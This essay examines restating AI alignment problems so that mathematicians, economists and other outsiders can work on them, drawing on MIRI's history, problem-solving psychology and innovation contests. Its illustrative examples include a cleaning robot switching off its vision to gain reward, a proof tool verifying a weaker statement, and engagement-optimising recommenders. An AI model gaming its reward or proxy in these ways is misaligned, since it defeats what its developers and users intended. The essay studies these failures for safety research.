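# Restating AI alignment problems so that researchers from other fields can work on them

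## The proposal and the argument for it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. For more than a decade, some people working on it have tried to get help by restating parts of the problem as questions in mathematics, statistics, economics or engineering. They hope that specialists in those fields can answer these questions without first learning much about AI, and perhaps without caring about it.

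### Alignment, and how developers train a model

A company that recommends videos or articles may want its recommendation system to benefit users, but benefit is hard to define, so the engineers score the system by how long people stay on the platform. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine describes the likely result: a post that misinforms people or makes them anxious scores well as long as it holds their attention. The system is working as built, because it produces what its score rewards, but the score is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that the engineers used in place of what they cared about.

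Scores matter this much because developers of modern AI train a system instead of writing rules for its behaviour. The system is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") to improve the output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train the network on billions or trillions of examples, a stage called pre-training. At this stage, a language model learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

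Developers then adjust the model with feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the feedback comes from an automatic check, for instance that a mathematical answer is right or that code works. Developers usually alternate between testing the model and training it this way until they are satisfied with the results.

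Next-word prediction has an exact score, so anyone can compute which of two models did better. Nobody has a formula for whether a model does what we intend. Human ratings record what the raters liked, automatic checks record what passed, and a model can do well on both without doing what we intended. Levine gives the hypothetical example of a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. Because of a flaw in how somebody defined its task, the tool returns a correct, computer-verified proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind.

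### Seekers, solvers and precise problems

The proposal involves a seeker and an outside solver. The seeker is a person or organization that has a problem and asks others to solve it, such as an AI company, a government institute, or a single researcher with a web page. The outside solver works on the problem without belonging to the field it comes from. The seeker gives the solver a problem statement, which describes the goal, what the solver may assume, which methods count, and how the seeker will judge answers. A restatement is a new problem statement meant to stand in for the original problem.

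Advocates of restatement usually want a precise problem, with terms defined clearly enough that people can agree whether an answer is correct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since 2000, separated such problems from vaguer ones in its strategy for 2013. MIRI (2013) used "philosophy problems" for open questions that people are too confused about to state crisply, such as how to extrapolate human values. It called others "math problems" and gave an example from logic. Suppose a program will replace itself with a new version only after proving that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove this in general even about itself, so the program cannot approve an exact copy of itself. A logician needs no view about the future of AI to start looking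 for a workable form of trust that avoids this obstacle.

Many alignment questions are far from that state. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed about twenty topics that seemed worth funding. One is whether learning systems can come with worst-case guarantees, which a theorist could probably turn into a conjecture. Another is how anyone could even define the "right" behaviour for an AI system. A third is finding simple models that capture key aspects of alignment and that people can study formally, so in that case Christiano wanted to fund the restatement itself.

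### The five premises

Getting from "alignment is hard" to "write parts of it up for other fields" takes five premises.

1. Restating a problem can bring it within reach of people who could not otherwise solve it.
2. Researchers can state important alignment questions precisely in the terms of other fields.
3. The restated question keeps what mattered in the original.
4. Capable outsiders will take up such problems and solve them.
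5. Researchers can separate out enough of alignment in this way to matter.

Premise 1 is a claim about problem solving in general, and one could test it without mentioning AI. A seeker has two main tools for making a problem workable for more people. Abstraction leaves out details of the original field that a solver does not need, and decomposition divides the problem into parts that people can solve separately and then combine.

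Advocates often support premise 2 with historical examples. MIRI's November 2013 essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* uses causality as its main example. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone learns what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without running an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. MIRI's strategy document adds more examples, including Claude Shannon's theory of information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's account of rational choice. These are good precedents, but neither text covers the philosophical questions that people tried and failed to turn into mathematics.

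The same essay makes a concession that bears on premise 3. It argues that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much less good at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. Its example is Solomonoff induction, a formal recipe for predicting from data. Some very sophisticated thinkers thought it had solved the problem of induction, but for subtle reasons it had not.

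A restatement's fidelity is how far solving it helps with the original problem. At best the restatement is a reduction, so a solver's answer can be turned into an answer to the original problem. More often it is an idealised model, a simplified setting in which a question has an exact answer but which differs from the real system. Precision does not guarantee fidelity, as an example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shows. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, since the reward doesn't depend on what happens to it. The designer could add a precise penalty for broken vases, but a room contains too many other breakable things to list, so the designer needs a general way to specify that the robot should have no side effects.

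One can make that precise by penalising the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of the room, *sᵢ*, and its state at the start, *s₀*. A mathematician could work with this quantity without ever seeing a robot. But a robot that minimises it will also resist changes it didn't cause, including those made by people in the room. A better version compares the future under the robot's actions with the future in which the robot does nothing. This requires a definition of "nothing", and stopping suddenly may be harmful if the robot is halfway across the room with a heavy box. The choice of distance also matters, because a spinning fan can count as a constant part of the room under one measure and as continual change under another. Each of these formulas states a precise problem, but mathematics cannot determine which one captures what the designer wants, and a solver who receives only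 the formula has no way to raise that question.

Premise 4 claims both that outsiders will take up the problems and that they will succeed. For the first claim, MIRI argued that research on AI strategy rests on assumptions many academics do not share, while a mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a crisp problem and may enjoy it "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem". As evidence, MIRI noted that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog. This shows that a capable outsider looked at the work, but not that he contributed to it.

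The last premise is that enough of the alignment problem can be restated for outside help to matter. If most of the danger lies in questions that nobody knows how to state, outsiders could solve every problem they are given and change little. In 2013, MIRI hoped that all of its philosophy problems would eventually become mathematical ones. A more modest advocate needs only some part of alignment to be separable from the rest, but must then say which part and how much solving it alone would help.

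### From MIRI's workshops to the invitations of 2025 and 2026

MIRI's attempt grew out of a workshop in November 2012, at which four researchers produced a new probabilistic logic in a week. In early 2013 the institute cut back its public outreach and made mathematics its priority. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, by its executive director Luke Muehlhauser, five workshops drew 35 researchers in the first year. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of those in mathematics, but only three held a faculty post, and nearly all were under 30. Muehlhauser had found earlier academic work related to every problem on the institute's list and concluded that many of them could be presented as ordinary open problems in logic, economics or computer science, sometimes without mentioning AI.

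The disappointments in the same review are at least as informative. The workshops introduced many new people to the problems, but less independent work followed than Muehlhauser had hoped. The top researchers MIRI wanted to attract complained most often that its problems were not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to make. Muehlhauser also thought that people made more progress when they saw the work as alignment research, while those who treated it as material for a mathematics journal could work all day on something very close to the real question and produce nothing useful. This is one director's impression after one year, drawn mostly from graduate students and postdocs, so it is weak evidence about what established mathematicians would do. It is more credible, however, because Muehlhauser had good reason to report the opposite.

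Others had doubts from the start. In October 2013 Muehlhauser and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky explained their plans to a few sceptics, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains the transcript. Jacob Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Dario Amodei asked why safety had to extend to the lowest level of a system's design, and was not convinced that opaque statistical components would make an AI dangerous.

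Three years later both men were among the six researchers, Christiano another of them, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They addressed a different group of outsiders, the mainstream of machine learning, and left superintelligence mostly out of it, because they thought that talk of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise. Their list has five problems, which they illustrate with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

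- avoiding side effects, such as the broken vase
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise the robot when asking a person about every object would cost too much
- safe exploration, so that trying out new ways to mop does not include putting a wet mop in an electrical socket
- robustness to distributional shift, when a robot trained in offices goes to work in a factory

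Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem. The experiments are less precisely defined than a conjecture in logic, but a machine-learning researcher could start on them the same week with ordinary tools. MIRI moved in the same direction that year with its own list of eight research areas. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises that list as a search for design principles that keep learning systems in line with their operators' interests.

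The earlier mathematical programme lost momentum. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion, one participant remembers MIRI trying to divide alignment into small, fun problems for mathematicians, then mostly giving up hope of finishing its technical agenda in time. But Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced that five researchers would continue this line of research at Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026.

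In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, opened a fund called the Alignment Project. Its call for *The Alignment Project* invited researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before", and its *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* sorted the questions by discipline, with separate lists for cryptography, complexity theory and economics. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and, by then worth £27 million, backed 60 of them. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution.

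So people from other fields will apply when grants run up to £1 million. But the figures do not show how many applicants were new to alignment, and an application may not lead to a result. There is also no second round to compare with, and UK AISI's page for *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Still, there are signs of interest that do not depend on the fund. In *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, the computer scientist Aaron Roth teaches training from human feedback as a problem in social choice (the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision), starting from Arrow's impossibility theorem.

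### Who makes the proposal, and who doubts it

The alignment team at UK AISI, which gives the clearest current statement of the proposal, expects many gaps in today's methods to become well-defined subproblems in existing fields. In a survey, Levine invites mathematicians with no AI safety experience to pick an open problem from their own area. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, wants to treat safety as cryptography treated secrecy, by replacing vague concepts with exact definitions and then building mechanisms that meet them.

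Resolution, which several members of the UK AISI team helped to found, is harder to classify. Its founders expect people from one branch of complexity theory to settle conjectures from another, but they plan to do most of their research in-house and to automate much of it. They also suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If that is right, the seeker has to do much of the hard work before any outsider sees the problem.

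The sceptics in the 2026 forum discussion go further. The commenter TsviBT does not think anyone can feasibly point newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. Another commenter finds many of the stated problems either ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician who has tried some of them replied that their impression was the same.

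## How restating a problem changes who can solve it

A problem that one person calls ill-defined or intractable may be routine for another, and psychologists have studied why since at least the 1940s. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on premise 1, the claim that some people can solve a problem only after it is restated. The results mostly support the premise, but some restatements make a problem much harder.

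### Structure depends on the solver

Herbert Simon, who helped to found both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, gave the account of problem structure that later writers start from. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

- There is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between in a "problem space".
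- The solver can also represent the moves, including illegal ones that are worth considering.
- Whatever the solver might learn about the problem fits into such a space too.
- If the problem involves acting in the world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these marks, so structure is a matter of degree. A problem needs much more than precision to have all of them. The test in the first item is enough to make a problem precise, because it lets people agree on whether an answer is correct. Fermat's Last Theorem was precise in this sense for more than 350 years before anyone proved it.

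The last item makes the label depend on the solver, because what is practical for one person or program is hopeless for another. Simon's example is the search for proofs in formal logic, which looks well structured because a machine can check each proof. But a person may find a proof by reasoning about the logic from outside, or by analogy with an earlier proof, and neither kind of knowledge is part of the space of formulas in which the problem was first stated. A solver limited to that space may fail to prove a theorem that is easy for someone who can draw on such knowledge.

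Designing a house is near the other end of the scale. The client can't supply a test for the right design, and nobody could list every material and layout that an architect might think of. Architects cope by dividing the work, so that at any moment they face a fairly well-structured piece of it, such as a heating system that must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Simon found the same pattern in a 1923 description of how the British navy designed battleships. Some fourteen departments took part, each with a clear task. The hardest stage came near the end, when their requirements overlapped and they had to meet to settle compromises. Anyone who sends parts of a problem to outsiders will still need to settle such compromises, probably without the outsiders present.

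Simon concluded that problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". This is encouraging for the proposal because it means that no problem is permanently ill structured. But somebody has to prepare the problem, and Simon granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into this. He rejected the stronger view that all the real work is in the preparation, arguing that only the first in a series of similar tasks would then be a problem. More than forty years later, *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) reviewed the research since and supported Simon's main claim that the same principles of problem solving apply across the whole range of problems, though differently as structure weakens.

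### The mutilated checkerboard

Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off an ordinary board of 64 squares leaves 62. A domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes would be just enough. Can they cover what remains?

Most people begin by laying dominoes, and keep ending up with two squares they can't cover. This doesn't prove the task is impossible, because there are far too many arrangements to try. Even an intact board has 12,988,816 complete tilings. The colours give a quicker answer. Adjacent squares have opposite colours, so each domino covers one black square and one white, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour. If both missing corners were white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain, so no arrangement of dominoes can cover the board.

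The checkerboard puzzle can be stated without mentioning colour. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, pose it for a plain array of one-inch squares, so a solver has to add the colours to use the colouring argument. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, calls a solution creative if it involves concepts that are absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it. His example is the colouring argument for the checkerboard.

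Machines face the same obstacle. In 1964 McCarthy wrote the puzzle in formal logic as a challenge for theorem-proving programs. Other researchers later showed that resolution, a standard method of automated proof, needs exponentially many steps on that formulation as the board grows, but that short proofs exist if the program may introduce additional variables. A good restatement can therefore save a great deal of work even when human psychology plays no part.

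The best-known experiment with human solvers is in Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990). They gave people different versions of the board, including a blank one and one with squares alternately labelled "bread" and "butter". People solved the puzzle more readily when the difference between neighbouring squares was more conspicuous. The labels make it easy to see that both missing corners were, say, butter, though solvers still have to find the proof. Kaplan and Simon suggest that people who get stuck stop searching among placements of dominoes and start searching for another way to describe the problem. Noticing what stays the same across their failures, such as the matching colours of the two squares left over, helps them do this. Vervaeke, in *Thinking and Reasoning Lecture 4*, doubts that finding a new description is ordinary search, because it seems to work by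 redirecting attention. On either account, the experimenters changed the result by presenting the board differently, and they already knew the answer when they chose the labels.

Knowledge that a solver already has can help in the same way as a label in the problem statement. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, found that chess players, who are used to thinking about the colours of squares, do better than other people on the checkerboard problem. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that they have no such advantage on a puzzle about eight coins. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* recounts an earlier finding by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot that chess masters were mediocre at checkers. A seeker may therefore do better to look for people whose habits of thought suit the problem statement than for "good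 problem solvers" in general.

Small changes in presentation can also matter in a practical task. In Karl Duncker's box problem, people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, tabulated the results of two experiments. When Duncker took the tacks out of the box first, everyone solved the problem; when he left them in, 42.9 per cent did, a figure consistent with three people out of seven. In a later experiment by Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg, people saw a picture of the items. All of them succeeded when every item had a label, 85 per cent when nothing had a label, and 77.1 per cent when the only label read "tacks". The effect was smaller in this experiment, but even one badly chosen label seems to have made the problem somewhat harder.

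### The same problem in disguise

The checkerboard experiments don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the problem and how much from its wording. Researchers can separate the two by writing several versions of a problem with the same structure but different wording. Psychologists have often done this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the puzzle has only 27 positions, and the shortest solution takes seven moves.

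In the disguised versions, three monsters hold globes of different sizes. In one, the monsters pass the globes to each other, and in another they shrink and expand them. Each position and each legal move corresponds to one in the original puzzle, so a perfect reasoner would find all the versions equally hard, but people took about twice as long when the monsters changed the globes as when they moved them. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon tried a wider range of disguises and found that the hardest took 16 times as long as the easiest. Their subjects typically explored for a long time, then finished quickly once they could plan two moves ahead. They could do this only after learning the rules so well that applying them took little thought, and the rules were much harder to keep in mind in some versions.

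The size of the effect depends on how people work on the problem. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move the pieces on a computer screen solved a version with changing globes in half the time it took people working on paper. The gap between easy and hard versions was also much smaller than in earlier studies. Part of the original difference therefore came from having to keep track of the pieces, which a good tool can do for the solver.

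The original puzzle with disks and pegs was the easiest version, so every disguise made the problem harder. Translating a question into another vocabulary has no value in itself, but it helps if the new terms leave the solver with less to remember or let them use rules they already know. A seeker who is used to the old terms will find it hard to judge whether the new ones do this.

### Noticing that a known solution fits

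A restatement may also help by reminding people of something they know. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with another of Duncker's problems. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions, so that they meet at the tumour. Before attempting the problem, some people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads leading to it, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

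Roughly one person in ten found the converging rays without reading any story. About three in ten did after reading about the general, and about three quarters did when the experimenters also told them that the story might help. Many people therefore knew the general's solution and could adapt it, but didn't notice that it was relevant.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to get people to notice an analogy without a hint. Adding a statement of the general principle or a diagram to a single story did little. Having people compare two stories with the same solution worked better, and the principle and the diagram then helped as well. Someone seeking help from another field might conclude that an abstract statement of the problem is a poor way to reach people there on its own, and that two or three contrasting examples should go with it.

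Outside solvers are in much the same position as the people who had read the story about the general. A statistician may know a theorem that would settle a question in another field but never connect the two. Restating the question in statistical terms works like the hint. But Gick and Holyoak could give a useful hint because they already knew that the story fitted the tumour problem, whereas a seeker has to know some statistics to suspect that the theorem applies.

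Experts also read a problem statement differently from beginners. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems by the law that would solve them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common.

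The contrast may look sharper than it is, because each group had only eight people. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2011), Andrew Mason and Chandralekha Singh repeated the task with three large introductory classes and found a large overlap between the better sorters in those classes and graduate students. Still, the basic finding suggests that specialists, who are beginners outside their own subject, may well sort a problem from an unfamiliar field by its objects. A restatement that brings out the underlying structure lets them use the expertise they have.

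Expertise can also make a problem harder to solve. Sheridan and Reingold, in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of players looking at positions that contained both a familiar good move and a better one elsewhere on the board. A familiar solution can stop people from finding the better one. This is one reason to involve outsiders, who don't share the habits of the field that is stuck. But if the seeker restates the problem to look like a standard exercise in the outsiders' field, the outsiders may apply the standard method and miss whatever made the problem unusual.

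### What puzzles cannot show about research

All this evidence comes from small problems with known answers, and it is limited even as evidence about puzzles. Batchelder and Alexander think very little is known about how people solve insight problems, in which the first way of looking at the problem leads nowhere. They complain that the field has too few experimental methods and too few well-classified problems, and that its findings do not generalise from one puzzle to the next.

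Research differs from these puzzles. According to Batchelder and Alexander, the solution to an insight problem typically uses knowledge the solver already has and follows quickly from the right representation, and people who failed to find it understand it as soon as they see it. A researcher with the right representation may still face ten more years of work, and the necessary knowledge may not exist. Nobody knows the answer yet either, so nobody can tell which hint would help.

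Laboratory experiments may exaggerate some difficulties. For *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995), Kevin Dunbar sat in on the meetings of molecular biology groups and found that the scientists frequently used analogies without prompting. But nearly all the analogies came from other work in biology, whereas the proposal needs connections between distant fields. Innovation contests, in which companies give real technical problems to strangers, are closer to what the proposal requires.

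Psychologists who disguise the Tower of Hanoi make sure that every version matches the original exactly, so a solution to one solves them all. Someone who restates a research problem usually has no guarantee that a solution to the new version will also solve the original.

### Four relations between a restatement and its original

How much a solution to the restated problem helps with the original depends on how the two problems are related. Most cases fit one of four relations, and dominoes can illustrate all four.

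A restatement is a **reduction** if there is a reliable way to turn any solution of it into a solution of the original. The domino problem can be reduced to one about networks, in which each square of the board is a point and lines connect the points of adjacent squares. The task is then to find a set of lines that touches every point exactly once. Each line in the set marks where to place a domino, so a person can solve the tiling problem without knowing anything about dominoes. Computer scientists have fast general methods for this network problem.

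To use a reduction, the seeker must show that any solution the solver might return can be translated back with a practical amount of effort. To conclude that the original problem has no solution because the restatement has none, the seeker must also show that every solution to the original would give a solution to the restatement. Otherwise, the original may have a solution even when the restatement has none. For example, the lack of a suitable set of lines proves that the board has no tiling only because every tiling would give such a set.

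Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of a reduction in real research. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that any counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve (the graph of a certain kind of cubic equation) that violated a well-known conjecture. Andrew Wiles, a specialist in elliptic curves, then proved enough of the conjecture to settle Fermat's theorem, completing the proof in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. The restatement brought the problem within reach of someone with different tools. But it took a leading number theorist to establish the link, and Wiles was already interested in the original problem, having wanted to prove the theorem since childhood.

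A **special case** is the original problem with a narrower range. Ralph Gomory proved that dominoes can always cover a chessboard with any one black square and any one white square removed. His proof uses a closed path that moves between adjacent squares and visits all 64 once, so the colours alternate along it. Removing one square of each colour leaves stretches of path with an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover.

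This settles every board of that kind, but not boards with more squares missing. If we remove the two black neighbours of a white corner and two white squares elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner. To apply a result about a special case to the original problem, one has to show either that the instance one cares about belongs to the special case or that the argument extends to it. Counterexamples are easier to apply. The board above is a single example, and it refutes the general claim that dominoes can cover any board with equal numbers of black and white squares.

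An **idealised model** makes some assumptions that are false of the original problem. Suppose a builder wants to pave a courtyard shaped like the mutilated checkerboard with 31 slabs, each the size of two squares. The theorem that this is impossible is correct, but it assumes that the slabs can't be cut. The builder can pave the courtyard by laying 30 whole slabs and sawing the last one in half.

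A solution to the model applies strictly to the model. To apply it to the courtyard, one must identify the assumptions it depends on and show that they hold there or that small departures from them make little difference. A model can also be used to find candidate solutions to the original problem. Simon describes an early program that left out much of a problem's detail, made a plan for the simplified version, and then tested the plan by trying to carry it out in the full one.

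A **proxy** replaces the goal with something measurable, as viewing time replaced benefit to users in the recommendation example. Simon's example is chess. The best move is well defined in principle, but no player can work through all possible continuations, so a chess program chooses the move that scores highest on an approximate evaluation function. That move may still leave the program far from winning.

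A high score on a proxy doesn't by itself show that the goal has been met. Suppose someone wants new board shapes that dominoes can cover, and ranks proposals by how nearly equal the numbers of black and white squares are. This is a sensible measure, since dominoes can't cover a board with unequal numbers. But a solver who sees only the ranking can get full marks with a board that has equal numbers but a corner square cut off from its neighbors, which no domino can cover. The proxy has to match the goal among the answers that capable people will find when they try to raise the score, not just in past cases, and the seeker usually has to establish this before seeing any of those answers.

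The same calculation can have more than one of these relations to the original problem. If a board has different numbers of black and white squares, counting them proves that dominoes can't tile it. If the numbers are equal, the count is only a proxy, and someone still has to look for a tiling.

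## Removing domain detail: evidence from innovation contests

Anyone who writes a problem for outsiders has to decide which details to leave out, usually without knowing the answer to the problem. In the tiling puzzle, neither the spots on the dominoes nor the colours of the squares affect whether an arrangement covers the board. The spots can be left out, but people solve the puzzle more readily when they can see the colours.

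In an innovation contest, a seeker publishes a problem statement, invites anyone to respond, and pays for the best solution. Companies, charities, biology laboratories and NASA have found outside solvers this way, and a few researchers have varied the problem statement to see what difference it makes.

### What abstraction leaves out

Abstraction leaves out only the details a solver does not need. A solver may need a detail because it affects which answers are correct or because it helps in finding one. The spots on the dominoes do neither, but the colours of the squares help in finding the proof.

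If the seeker omits only details that don't affect whether an answer is correct, any answer to the abstract problem also answers the original, so the restatement is a reduction. Whether the abstract problem is easier to solve depends on what the solvers already know and how much the omitted details would have helped them.

Simplifying a problem changes which answers are correct. If the seeker puts the two missing corners back to make the puzzle easier, solvers will soon return a tiling, but it won't fit the original board. A simplified problem can still be worth solving as a special case or an idealised model if the seeker can show how its answer bears on the original.

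A vague statement leaves people unsure which answers are correct. "Cover the board as neatly as possible" is vague because two people could disagree about whether a given arrangement succeeds. An abstract statement can still be precise, as most of pure mathematics is.

Removing jargon changes a problem's wording but not its content. In *How task instructions impact the creativity of designers and ordinary participants*, Chaffois, Gillier and colleagues (2015) quote a request published by InnoCentive, a company that offers prizes for solutions to its clients' problems. The client wanted an industrial-scale catalytic method for turning n-butane into butanol with air or oxygen, without oxidising it too far. Calling n-butane "a gas found in cigarette lighters" would help a general reader follow the request, but only someone who knew chemistry could answer it. To abstract the problem, the client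 would have to find a part of it that doesn't depend on chemistry, and there may not be one.

### How a seeker writes a contest problem

Dwayne Spradlin, then InnoCentive's chief executive, set out the company's method in *Are You Solving the Right Problem?* (2012). He illustrates it with EnterpriseWorks/VITA, a non-profit that wanted to bring clean drinking water to people who lacked it.

The seeker first states what it needs, why, and how it will measure success. EnterpriseWorks, for example, wanted families to have enough water for the day without walking long distances to fetch it. The seeker then asks whether it should be working on this problem and who will put a solution into practice. EnterpriseWorks worked through local businesses, so it needed something that families would buy and shops could sell.

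The next step is to find out what others have tried. The team surveyed 20 countries and carried out five field studies. Many homes already had a hard roof that could collect rain, and storage was the most expensive part of the system. Thailand had put 5 million large cement jars into use in five years, but this had required cheap cement and good roads. In Uganda, villagers found even an empty 50-gallon barrel difficult to carry along a path.

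The team wrote the problem statement only after this work. By then it had narrowed "access to clean water" to a storage device that cost no more than $20 installed, held at least 125 gallons, and was light enough for one adult to carry half a mile over rough ground. Experts in collecting rainwater had told the team that nobody could meet that price, so it looked for people outside the field. The statement also covered what entrants should submit (a written explanation and detailed drawings), what the winner would receive ($15,000), and how EnterpriseWorks would compare the entries. The winner, a German inventor whose company designed tourist submarines, proposed a thin waterproof bag inside a strong woven one.

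Field tests revealed a requirement missing from the problem statement. The outer bag was white, and women in Uganda pointed out that it would immediately look dirty, so EnterpriseWorks made it brown. The team also reshaped the bag for stability and raised its capacity to 350 gallons. It learned that these changes were needed by going back to the people who needed the water, and an entrant working from the statement alone could not have discovered them.

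Most of the effort in this case went into deciding what to ask for, which came before the wording. On wording, Spradlin advises seekers to be "extremely specific but not unnecessarily technical". The statement should avoid jargon and assume no knowledge of the field, but it should include detailed requirements and probably an account of earlier attempts. A good abstract statement may therefore be longer than a note between specialists.

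A case from the oil industry comes closer to pure abstraction. Crude oil thickens in cold water, and petroleum engineers had struggled for years to pump it from clean-up barges. The Oil Spill Recovery Institute described the task as a problem of viscosity in materials and left out industry terms. A chemist who worked with cement won $20,000 for suggesting modified construction equipment that would vibrate the oil to keep it fluid.

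Some of Spradlin's other cases combine abstraction with other changes. NASA wanted better forecasts of solar flares, and asked for a model that would fit 30 years of its space weather data. This opened the contest to people who understood data but knew nothing about the sun, and gave them instant feedback. A semi-retired radio engineer produced forecasts eight hours ahead with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with four hours and at most 50 per cent before. Prize4Life, a charity concerned with the nerve disease ALS, asked for a quick way to measure the disease's progression rather than for a cure, and paid $1 million for a method. This goal was new and narrower, and its value depends on whether the charity was right that poor measurement was holding back the search for treatments.

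All of these are successes that the head of the company chose to describe. According to Spradlin, InnoCentive's success rate rose from 34 per cent in 2006 to 57 per cent in 2011. He credits both better questions and a better community of solvers, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

Independent researchers have also studied this work inside the client firms. Sieg, Wallin and von Krogh (2018), in *A Problem in the Making*, studied how seven firms turned internal problems into ones they could share with strangers, and concluded that using contests affects the firm's own organisation. *Managerial challenges in open innovation* followed seven chemical companies that worked with the same intermediary. All seven had trouble choosing the right problems, formulating them in a way that left room for novel solutions, and getting their own scientists to take part. The scientists' participation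 matters for abstraction because they are best placed to say which details a solver can do without.

### An immune-genetics problem without the biology

The best-documented case of abstraction in a contest comes from immunology. Each B cell, a cell that produces antibodies, builds its own antibody gene by joining segments from a common stock. Fewer than 100 segments for one part of the human antibody can give rise to about 10³⁰ different molecules, because cells also insert, delete and change DNA letters. Biologists who sequence these genes need to work out which segments each one came from. This is difficult because the segments are often short and the changes numerous. A typical experiment also yields about 100,000 sequences.

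In *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013) turned this into a task for programmers. The solver receives 100,000 strings of letters. Each was made by joining three shorter strings, one from each of the known sets A, B and C. Letters were inserted or deleted at the joins, and other letters in the joined string were changed. The task is to write a program that identifies the three original strings.

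The statement contained no biological concepts. The organisers also dropped any requirement to use the methods that biologists preferred. The test data still reflected the biology, because the organisers built it from all the known segments and matched the rates of insertion, deletion and mutation to those in real antibody genes. Entrants could therefore produce programs suited to real sequences without considering where the numbers came from. A biologist could turn an answer back into a statement about genes by looking up the three strings.

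The data came in three sets. Entrants could download the first to develop their programs. The organisers kept the second private and used it to give entrants a running score. They reserved the third for the final ranking, so that nobody could win by tailoring a program to examples already seen. The score combined accuracy with speed. Entrants knew how the organisers calculated it, and it alone determined the prizes. The organisers wanted a program that was at least as accurate as existing ones and could process 100,000 sequences in 30 seconds or less on an ordinary desktop computer.

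They ran the contest for two weeks, with $6,000 in prizes, on TopCoder, a website where more than 400,000 software developers competed on programming problems. It drew 733 participants, of whom 122 submitted code. These 122 came from 69 countries. Of them, 44 per cent were professionals and the rest were students. None was a computational biologist, and only five said they came from research and development or the life sciences. They submitted 654 versions of their code and reported spending an average of 22 hours each.

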